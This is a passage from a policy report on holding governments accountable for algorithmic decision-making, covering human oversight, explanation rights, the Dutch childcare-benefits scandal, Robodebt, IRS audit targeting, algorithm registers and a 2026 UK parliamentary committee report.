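Researchers therefore have to look separately at what people do with right and wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people follow right advice or reject wrong advice more often, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The study found no measurable fall in how often people rejected wrong advice. But the researchers warn that the improvement is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

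Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020), in *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, studied decisions about whether to grant asylum or a residence permit in the Netherlands. They could not recruit enough immigration officials, so most participants were master's students preparing for government work. Each person decided 30 cases without help, with a machine-learning system, or with a system of readable rules. The machine-learning system gave a recommendation and a level of certainty. The rule-based system also let participants see which rules had led to its recommendation. The researchers made half of each system's recommendations wrong.

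| Average correct decisions out of 30 | No help | Machine learning | Readable rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience of applying for a permit | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 |
| Had applied for a Dutch permit | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 |

Anyone who followed every recommendation would have got only 15 right, so participants were clearly checking the advice. They got about one more case in 30 right with readable rules than with machine learning. Janssen and colleagues attribute this to the rules being open to inspection, but the two systems also differed in how they reached their recommendations. Experience made a larger difference, with participants who had once applied for a permit themselves getting about three more cases right on average, though they still missed some of the errors.

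Experiments with police officers are less encouraging. In the Dutch escape-route study, explanations did not increase officers' trust in the recommendations. A later study, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), tested several forms of explanation for a system that predicts where crimes will occur. None helped participants trust the system to the right degree, and participants often showed confirmation bias. However, only 12 of the 192 participants were police officers, so the study provides little evidence about how officers differ from the public.

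An explanation that looks well supported can mislead doctors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions correctly 70.8% of the time alone and 82.6% with a language model. When the physician was wrong and the model right, physicians adopted the model's answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. When the physician was right and the model wrong, they resisted the model's answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. Answers with and without citations may have differed in other ways, but the result is still a warning for supervisors, because a draft decision that cites the correct statute can look just as well supported.

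Language models can help officials too. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers with factual questions when the chatbots were accurate, but it is hard to know when they are. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) describes how a person may accept flawed advice only because the explanation agrees with what they already believe.

According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, explanations help mainly when checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided, and when users have a good reason to check. The explanation "With one complaint instead of two, the score would have been 0.26" may meet the first condition, because the planner can open the two complaints and see whether both concern the noodle bar. A chart that gives complaints a share of 0.16 is much harder to check,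 and a planner with 2.4 minutes is likely to accept or ignore it.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can receive an allowance for much of the cost of childcare. The tax authority pays it in advance and settles the final amount later. From 2013 the authority used a risk classification model to select applications for officials to check by hand. Developers had trained it on past applications recorded as correct or incorrect. One of its features was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

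Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials who checked these files were not told why the model had scored the files as high-risk. An official who doesn't know the reason for a score cannot test it against the facts and has to search the whole file for a defect. The officials also could not have noticed that nationality had raised the score.

If officials found that parents could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's allowance. For example, if childcare cost €15,000, the allowance covered €12,000, and the parents could prove they had paid only €2,700 of their €3,000 share, they might have to repay all €12,000. If the authority had instead reduced the allowance in proportion to the missing €300, they would have owed €240. The authority also refused payment plans suited to their income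 to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence.

The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. Many families lost tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes.

Officials came to suspect many of the best-known victims without using the model. In 2014 a fraud team stopped the allowances of about 300 families because they all used the same childminding agency. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of these families.

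In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality, including in the model, was unlawful and discriminatory, and it later imposed a fine of €2.75 million. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the following month. A second parliamentary inquiry, in 2024, again found failings in all three branches of government.

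The model and the law caused different parts of the harm. The model made a check more likely for some parents, partly because of their nationality, which was unjust even if the check found nothing. The law and its enforcement turned a missing receipt into a ruinous debt. If the authority had replaced the model with a lottery and changed nothing else, it would have spread the checks more evenly but still ruined families. If it had kept the model and reclaimed only the money parents were not entitled to, the discrimination would have continued, but most debts would have been far smaller.

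Better explanations could have helped officials object to the model, but they would have done little for parents whose files did contain a small defect, because the authority and the courts believed the law left them no choice about the amount.

### How Dutch inspectorates divide the work

Lorenz and colleagues interviewed senior staff at three Dutch regulators in 2020 about how they fit algorithms into their work. They describe two ways staff can fail to combine an algorithm's output with their professional knowledge. Staff may let the output override everything else they know, or they may dismiss it as unhelpful and carry on as before, which researchers call buffering.

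The Authority for the Financial Markets, which looks for market manipulation, uses its models only to decide which cases experts should examine first. The models could produce hundreds of alerts a day, far more than the experts could check. The experts work out for themselves whether a trader's behaviour is suspicious and what offence it might involve. This leaves them more room for judgment than if the software named a suspected offence and they had to confirm or reject it, though they still know that the model rated a high-ranked case as suspicious.

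The transport inspectorate involves its staff earlier. Inspectors identify the problems in their field, and data scientists work out what data and models could help. Reviewers then question the developers over a series of sessions about possible bias, explainability and unintended consequences. An inspector who has seen how colleagues built a model for ships, for example, is more likely to know which facts about a ship it leaves out. Lorenz and colleagues offer both arrangements as illustrations and did not measure whether either leads to better decisions.

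### Whether a human in the loop is a real safeguard

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), technology policy scholar Ben Green examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, because they are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong and explanations do not reliably help. He also argues that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms, because official oversight makes them seem safe.

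Green's second objection is that if an algorithm causes harm, the agency can blame the official who approved its output, although managers chose the system and a company may have built it. A planner who approves 1,000 restaurants in a week would be blamed for errors that nobody could have found in that time. Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to show by experiment that the proposed oversight works.

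Some regulators share part of this concern. Karanicolas says that merely inserting a human in the loop is unsatisfactory because the review is not always meaningful. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consider it more important to retain overall accountability. A senior manager can change a model, hire more staff or switch the system off, while the person who approves individual outputs usually cannot.

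The best evidence for keeping officials involved in decisions comes from a technical fault that caused the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the child welfare model in Pennsylvania, to display wrong scores for some families. A fully automatic system would have acted on every wrong score, but the staff who handled the calls could still consult the families' records. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding a high score required a supervisor's approval.

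These findings are easier to reconcile if errors in a single case are separated from errors that show up only across many cases. The Pennsylvania staff had other information about the same family, and a planner can find a misfiled complaint. But neither can tell from individual files that a model wrongly flags one group twice as often as another. Detecting that requires a count of errors across many cases, like Amsterdam's, so a caseworker cannot do both checks even if a rule makes them responsible for both.

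It is also hard to prove afterwards that an official deferred too much. An official who overrides only 2% of scores may be too passive, or the model may be excellent. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that automation bias is difficult to prove without knowing what an unbiased decision would have been, and people often disagree about that where fairness is at stake. It describes expert testimony as the only workable form of proof for now.

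A supervisor could directly test whether officials catch factual errors. The food inspectorate could add 50 files with deliberate mistakes, such as another restaurant's complaint or a wrong opening date, to the planners' list and remove them before any inspector acted on them. If the planners caught 45, the noodle bar's owner would have some reason to trust their approval. If they caught five, the inspectorate would have to give them more time or better information, or stop presenting their approval as a safeguard.

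## Public accountability for the whole system

Managers, data scientists and sometimes a software company decide what the food inspectorate's model predicts, which past inspections it learns from, and how often small restaurants get a visit. Even a planner who caught all 50 planted errors would have had no part in those decisions. The public can hold the people who make them to account only if it is clear who is responsible for each one.

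### From the vendor to the minister

Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, applies Bovens's definition of accountability to public bodies that use AI. Busuioc argues that opacity undermines accountability at every stage, from what an actor tells a forum to the consequences the actor faces. A parliamentary committee that cannot find out how a model works cannot test the agency's explanation of it, and so has no good way to decide whether a failure calls for a sanction, a repair or compensation.

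Busuioc insists that the actors are still people, and gives each of them duties. Managers should buy only tools that let their staff explain decisions, have outsiders vet those tools, and keep monitoring them. Officials who rely on a score should know broadly how the model works and how it can fail. Developers should spell out the value choices in their design, such as which errors they treated as worse. At the food inspectorate, the duties might fall like this:

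| Who answers | For what | To whom | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the inspectorate | Using a model at all, its purpose and the checks on it | Minister, parliament, audit office | May not know what the developers chose |
| Data scientists | The label, the training data and the tests | Head of the inspectorate, auditors | Cannot trace one score through 500 trees |
| Software company | The design and any known faults | The inspectorate, under its contract | Trade secrets |
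| Planner or inspector | Acting on the score in one case | Superiors, courts | Cannot see why the restaurant scored high |

The software company is often the hardest party to hold to account. A Wisconsin judge referred to a man's COMPAS score when sentencing him to six years in prison. Neither the judge nor the man knew how the company had calculated the score, because the method was a trade secret, and the state's Supreme Court held that this did not breach his right to due process. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, points out how much power such a company has. Changing bail decisions across many American jurisdictions used to require going through lawmakers or courts, but the head of the company behind COMPAS could do it by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness.

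Officials may have no explanation to give the people affected by a decision. According to *Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022), Dutch parents who challenged decisions in the childcare benefits scandal were told that officials could not access the algorithm's inputs. Some officials reportedly justified decisions by saying "because the algorithm said so".

Busuioc concludes that no model used for high-stakes public decisions should be secret or unreadable. Following this rule would remove three of the four obstacles in the table. The head of the inspectorate might still not know what the developers chose, because a readable formula doesn't show decisions such as the French benefits agency's choice to leave underpayments out of its target.

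### Why citizens are owed an explanation

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) starts from what people need to look after their own interests, which she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to influence the rules, adjust their behaviour to them, and challenge mistakes. This matters most in institutions that have power over people who cannot leave, as an inspectorate has over restaurant owners.

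In Vredenburgh's view, such institutions owe people two kinds of explanation. The first states the rule and the main reasons for it, so that people can object to the rule or to how an official applied it. The second is causal and describes what people generally have to do to achieve the result the rule rewards. Vredenburgh says that producing this second kind "requires doing social science". The inspectorate could not get a causal explanation from its risk model and would need evidence like that from OSHA's lottery.

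Neither kind has to trace every step of a single decision. Vredenburgh accepts that detailed personal explanations would cost too much and that most people could not use them without help. She proposes a general description of the rules, along with experts people can consult for free.

Her best example of how much people can learn from a general description is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and then loses her job and claims benefits. The scheme spread her income evenly over 26 fortnights, so she seemed to have earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully declared no income. Anyone with seasonal work can see the mistake once they know the method. In 2019 the government conceded in court that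 a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful, and later refunded more than A$700 million.

Lazar thinks that explanations are owed mainly to the political community, and only partly to the person affected. He imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint 100 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. A constable then orders a resident to pick up some rubbish. The town meant to give the constables authority, but Lazar argues that the attempt failed because the resident can't tell that this one has any. A government that uses secret or incomprehensible systems is in a similar position. Its citizens authorised it to govern within limits, but they can't tell whether it has stayed within them.

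Lazar thinks the authority must be able to explain a decision if called on, in terms that a reasonably competent citizen could follow, but need not explain every decision. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises what he thinks the explanation must cover: the decision rules, whether the training data are suitable evidence, whether the process is robust, and whether it reaches the right decisions for the right reasons. The imaginary inspectorate that sent most of its inspectors to one district would not meet the requirement on training data, however clearly it described its formula.

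Other philosophers doubt that there is a general right to an explanation. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, thinks the explanations people want may be impossible to extract from automated systems, and would judge those systems by their outcomes. To do this, a supervisor would first have to check some firms at random, because otherwise it would know the outcomes only for the firms it chose to check.

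### Pamuk's case for justifying the system

Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, accepts that governments owe explanations and asks which kind would give citizens more power. She begins with counterfactual explanations and agrees with their supporters that these can help people change an unfavourable decision. But the person has to take the advice on trust, because a counterfactual doesn't give the reasons for the decision or indicate how reliable the process was. Whoever picks one counterfactual out of many also gains influence over what the person does next.

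She imagines a child protection model that lists what parents should change if they want to keep their child, such as getting treatment for a mental illness, giving up alcohol or moving house. Few parents would dare refuse, even if the advice made no sense to them. Those who complied would also fit the model's patterns better, which would make the model look more accurate and make it harder to reform.

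Pamuk next considers transparency, by which she means publishing a model's technical details along with charts from methods such as SHAP. Most citizens cannot read this material and have to rely on experts, who often work for the companies that built the systems. Those experts decide what to emphasise and what counts as bias. Several research teams have studied the Allegheny child welfare tool, which is unusually open, and they disagree about whether it is biased. Pamuk notes that the dispute has stayed among academics. County officials have not explained their trade-offs to the families most affected.

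Pamuk argues that citizens need a justification of the whole system. An authority could justify the result in one case, the decision rule, the target that the model is built to predict, the quality of its training, or its effects on society. Counterfactuals and technical disclosure deal with the individual result and the rule. Pamuk wants officials to defend the target, the training and the social effects in public, because those show who gains and who loses. Officials can do this without knowing why one feature predicts another.

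Pamuk thinks legal compliance is too narrow a standard for judging the system, because a new model can shift burdens between groups much as a new tax or benefit rule does. Citizens should therefore judge the system as they judge policies, by standards they argue over in politics. They should do so in places where officials have something to lose, such as parliamentary hearings, public consultations and the press.

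Her strongest case is the formula used to predict A-level grades in England in 2020, when exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. It used each school's past results and teachers' rankings of their pupils. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The formula was authorised, applied consistently, and did not discriminate on any legally protected ground. People were still furious, because it favoured private schools. Officials had to explain that they had designed it to prevent grade inflation by keeping results close to those of earlier years. The head of the exams regulator and the education department's most senior civil servant both lost their posts.

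However, those students already knew what grades their teachers had predicted, so they could see at once how much the formula had lowered their grades. Restaurant owners have no such comparison, so they do not know whether another model, or a lottery, would have sent the inspector elsewhere. If a supervisor wants people to judge its choices, it has to calculate and publish that comparison, as the French agency did when it reported what share of checks fell on single parents.

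Pamuk may also be too pessimistic about dependence on experts, which is much less worrying when some of them work for the people challenging the authority. Busuioc and colleagues argue that lawyers, academics and campaign groups can examine disclosed documents and raise the alarm for people who could not read them. The French claimants, for example, went through the benefits model feature by feature once its code was public. Busuioc and colleagues see a greater danger in replacing documents with explanations, because the authority then controls what people are told.

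### The owner who wants reasons for one visit

Suppose the inspectorate follows Pamuk's advice. Its head tells a parliamentary committee that the model predicts serious breaches because those make the most people ill, that small restaurants get twice as many visits as large ones, and that this approach finds 100 more breaches a year than a simple rota would. The committee can debate whether that is fair, but the noodle bar's owner still wouldn't learn from the head's report that one of the two complaints on file was about the restaurant next door.

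Pamuk intends her approach to supplement legal challenges, so she would send the owner to court with that grievance. But an owner who trades through a limited company often has no legal right to learn why an inspector came. It would help to send the owner a short notice with the facts on file and a statement that the bar would not have been on the list with one complaint instead of two. This would take the inspectorate little work, since a program could produce the notice for every restaurant.

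Pamuk's worry about dependence hardly applies to a notice like this, because the owner can use it to find a mistake without having to reorganise the business around the score. The worry would apply if the notice said that filing on time would keep inspectors away.

The reasons given for individual decisions also help the public judge the whole system. One complaint recorded against the wrong address is an accident, but if 60 owners report the same error, the inspectorate's method of matching complaints to addresses is probably faulty. Averages in a report to parliament would not reveal that fault.

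### Whether human decisions are any clearer

Defenders of opaque models often reply that people are opaque too, an argument Zerilli, Knott and colleagues made in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). Judges and officials explain their decisions by citing their aims and beliefs, and nobody asks what happened in their brains. Their explanations may also leave out biases they never noticed. If society accepts this from people, demanding a full account of a model's inner workings sets a double standard, and it could lead authorities to reject a model that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace.

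Chicago's food inspectors illustrate the problem Zerilli and colleagues describe. Each citation would have looked reasonable by itself, and people found the gap between strict and lenient groups when they analysed the data.

Vredenburgh agrees that bureaucracies can be as opaque as algorithms. Her main example is Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what he is accused of, and she applies the right to explanation to both. She thinks the requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, because software makes many explanations easy to produce. An analyst can rerun a restaurant's file through the software a thousand times with small changes, but nobody can have an inspector reassess it that many times.

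Pamuk gives other reasons to demand more of models than of people. A parent can argue with a caseworker, who may be moved by what the parent says, but automation can remove that conversation. People can also usually make some sense of another person's demands, while the patterns a model uses may seem absurd to them.

A model's mistakes can also affect more restaurants than an inspector's. An unusually strict inspector affects a few hundred restaurants, and an owner may get a different inspector next year. One model scores all 10,000, so the same mistake affects every restaurant it applies to, every year, until somebody corrects it. That is a good reason to test a model more thoroughly than any single inspector, but it does not justify keeping an unexamined group of inspectors instead. The argument of Zerilli and colleagues is most useful against people who would keep such a group.

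### What American tax audits were aimed at

The best evidence that the choice of target is a political matter comes from the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Suppose it has time to audit one of two taxpayers:

| | Chance that an audit finds an error | Tax owed if it does | Average tax recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayer A | 60% | $500 | $300 |
| Taxpayer B | 20% | $20,000 | $4,000 |

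Two models can both be perfectly accurate and still rank taxpayers differently. A model that predicts whether an audit will find anything puts taxpayer A first, while one that predicts how much the audit will recover puts taxpayer B first.

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) tested this choice on real IRS data and found that switching from predicting the chance of an error to predicting its amount moved audits substantially towards people with high incomes and raised more revenue. People with almost no income were audited unusually often, at a rate of about 1.2% for the 2014 tax year. Without the projects that checked eligibility for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the pay of low earners through the tax system, the rate would have been about 0.7%.

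Elzayn, Smith and colleagues compared audit rates by race in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2023), using records of about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits for the same year. The IRS does not record race, so they used each taxpayer's name and neighbourhood to estimate the probability that the taxpayer was Black. Because these estimates contain errors, they used two methods that they expected to err in opposite directions. They concluded that the IRS had audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

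Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the tax credit. To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues built alternative selection models for these claimants and compared whom each would pick. A model designed to find the largest amounts of unpaid tax did not select Black claimants for audit at a higher rate than others. The rate for Black claimants tended to rise if the model was designed to avoid audits that found nothing, or to find only wrongly paid credits and ignore other unpaid tax. It also tended to rise if the IRS limited how many complicated returns, such as those with business income, it audited.

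Each of these aims sounds sensible, since an audit that finds nothing wastes everybody's time and a simple return is cheap to check by post. None of them refers to race, and someone who read the model's weights would have had no reason to suspect the result. Showing what the aims led to required a decision about the target and a count of who was audited under each alternative.

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the Senate that the agency's early findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at higher rates than would be expected from their share of the population. In September he announced that the IRS would substantially cut its audits by mail of the Earned Income Tax Credit and several similar credits, and was changing how it chose the remaining cases. These steps changed the agency's conduct, but they do not establish that the racial gap in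 audit rates has closed.

This is close to the process Pamuk describes, with an agency head who had to defend a target to elected politicians. It also depended on experts and on the government's willingness to let them see the tax records. A supervisor that does not share its data will rarely face such a study.

### What people say they want

If the public is to set the standards, its views on accuracy and explanation matter. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. Participants preferred AI systems that people could understand, and cared most about this when the stakes were high or the system allocated something scarce. But when they had to choose between accuracy and being able to understand the system, they tended to choose accuracy, including in those situations.

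British respondents leaned the other way. In a survey published in 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked roughly 4,000 people which of several statements came closest to their opinion. About one in ten said that making the most accurate decision matters more than explaining it. Around three in ten said that an explanation should be given in some circumstances even if that made the decision less accurate. About a quarter said that an explanation should always be given, and another quarter wanted humans to make the decisions and explain them.

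The wording probably explains some of the difference. The British survey let people reject automated decisions outright and did not specify how much accuracy they would lose. Preferences also depend on the type of decision. In 2019, two British citizens' juries of 18 members each heard from experts and discussed the trade-off in detail. They mostly preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, but gave explanations at least as much weight in recruitment and criminal justice.

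When the two institutes repeated their survey in 2025, 72% of people said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62%. About two thirds said the same about procedures for appealing against decisions.

None of these questions was about choosing whom to inspect, where diners gain from an accurate model and owners gain from one they can understand. A more useful question would state the trade-off, for example whether people would accept 20 more undetected breaches a year in return for a model that officials could read.

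### What a supervisor can publish without helping evaders

Supervisors often refuse to publish details on the ground that firms would use them to avoid detection. The risk is real for some information and negligible for the rest:

| Information | Use to someone who wants to evade a check | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, legal basis and label | Very little | Everyone |
| Checks and errors by type of firm | Usually little | Everyone |
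| Features that are costly to change, such as fridge temperature | Little, and the change may be an improvement | Everyone |
| Features that are cheap to change, such as the filing date | Considerable | Auditors and courts |
| Exact weights and cutoffs | Considerable | Auditors and courts, and the public once the model is out of use |

Pamuk's kind of justification mainly requires the information in the first two rows, so the need to keep a cutoff secret is no reason to withhold that information. Vredenburgh adds that a causal explanation discourages gaming, because people learn from it what produces the good result. An owner who learns that regular fridge servicing prevents breaches can use this knowledge only by making the food safer.

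*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) distinguishes direct accountability, where the public sees the information, from indirect accountability, where auditors see it on the public's behalf. It argues that both can make an authority accountable to the public. Indirect accountability works only if the auditors can demand the information they need and publish their conclusions. Busuioc and colleagues warn that secrecy rules can also keep information from courts and parliaments, or let them see it only in confidence.

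Karanicolas suggests that American agencies should withhold information only if releasing it would clearly harm the administration of justice and that harm would outweigh the public interest in knowing.

A British case shows how hard it can be to decide what to withhold. In 2024 the Department for Work and Pensions released an internal analysis of a model that flags requests for advance benefit payments as possible fraud. The analysis found statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality, but the department withheld details of which groups fared worse. Ordinary claimants can't change their age to avoid a check, but a gang applying with stolen identities could choose people of an age the model flags less often. Karanicolas's test would require the department to show that this danger is serious enough to justify withholding the details from the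 affected groups.

### What registers, assessments and audits have achieved

An algorithm register is a public list of the systems that authorities use, usually describing each one's purpose and data. The main problem with registers has been missing entries. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in early 2024, but it contained only 33 records in January 2025, according to parliament's Public Accounts Committee. In the Netherlands, the national audit office found 433 AI systems in central government in 2024, and only about 5% of them were in the public register. The authorities had not assessed the risks of roughly half of the 433 systems.

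In *Financial regulators need to build ethics into their AI systems*, Resch reports from a 2025 survey that 5% of financial authorities publish transparency reports on how AI affects their supervisory decisions. Only 6% conduct regular ethical audits, and 37% have no formal governance or ethical framework for AI in supervision. When asked about barriers to using AI, 8.1% named bias or discrimination. Resch suspects that this figure is low because some authorities don't check for bias.

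An authority that carries out an impact assessment must consider the harm a system could do before using it. Canada has required these assessments for many automated decisions since 2019, and the duties increase with the level of risk. Researchers counted about 300 automated tools in the federal government in 2024, when departments had published fewer than 30 assessments, but compliance is hard to judge because many of those tools may fall outside the rule. A deeper problem, according to Karanicolas, is that assessments deal with predictable, easily counted harms better than they protect individuals or anticipate surprises. He recommends that agencies consider the worst case even if it seems unlikely, and plan how they would retire a system that fails.

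Audits have produced the clearest results because the auditors examined the systems themselves. In 2022 the Dutch national audit office examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet its basic requirements. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crimes will happen. Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that a model used to choose welfare recipients for investigation could be biased, and the city suspended it the same year. An audit office can demand documents, has technical staff or can hire them, and reports to elected politicians, so it meets most of Bovens's requirements for a forum. However, it can examine only a few systems a year.

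Auditors and courts depend on decision logs, records of what a system did in each case. A useful log would include the restaurant's file as it stood that day, the version of the model, the score, and the name of the planner who approved the visit. Busuioc noted in 2020 that many systems used for decisions such as benefit eligibility kept no such records. The EU's AI Act will require authorities that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but an appeal can easily take longer. The amendment of July 2026 postponed this duty along with the others. There is little evidence yet on whether logs change how officials behave. So far, they are mainly valuable because nobody can reconstruct a disputed score without them.

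Consultation has the weakest record of the five. Karanicolas recommends forums in which the public takes part and even shares decisions, but says their success depends on whether participants can influence policy. Amsterdam tested Smart Check over the objections of the council that represents benefit recipients, and dropped the model only when the trial failed. Karanicolas fears that agencies will settle for transparency and neglect accountability, which requires that the public be able to change something.

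### The British parliament's report of September 2026

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, spent more than a year on these problems in Britain. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), draws on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings. The committee found that people often do not know that AI has affected them, that the law is patchy, and that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. It wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm, which would help an inspectorate whose software supplier refuses to answer questions.

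Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations from a UK parliamentary committee. The committee asks for a dedicated AI law, prior approval for systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and due diligence by everyone in the supply chain. It also wants one independent regulator that could set transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing. According to UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee does not think that having a "human in the loop" is enough by itself to count as meaningful human involvement.

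Anyone using a system that has significant effects on people would have to disclose its use and give a "full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for". The noodle bar's owner would then learn that the inspectorate uses a model to choose whom to visit, but the inspectorate would not have to explain why the model predicts breaches rather than illnesses, or how visits are distributed across different kinds of restaurant. This is the kind of information that mattered in the American tax case, and the proposed regulator could ask for it in a code of practice.

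The government had two months to reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments. The campaign group, which gave evidence to the committee, has since written to the prime minister with other organisations.
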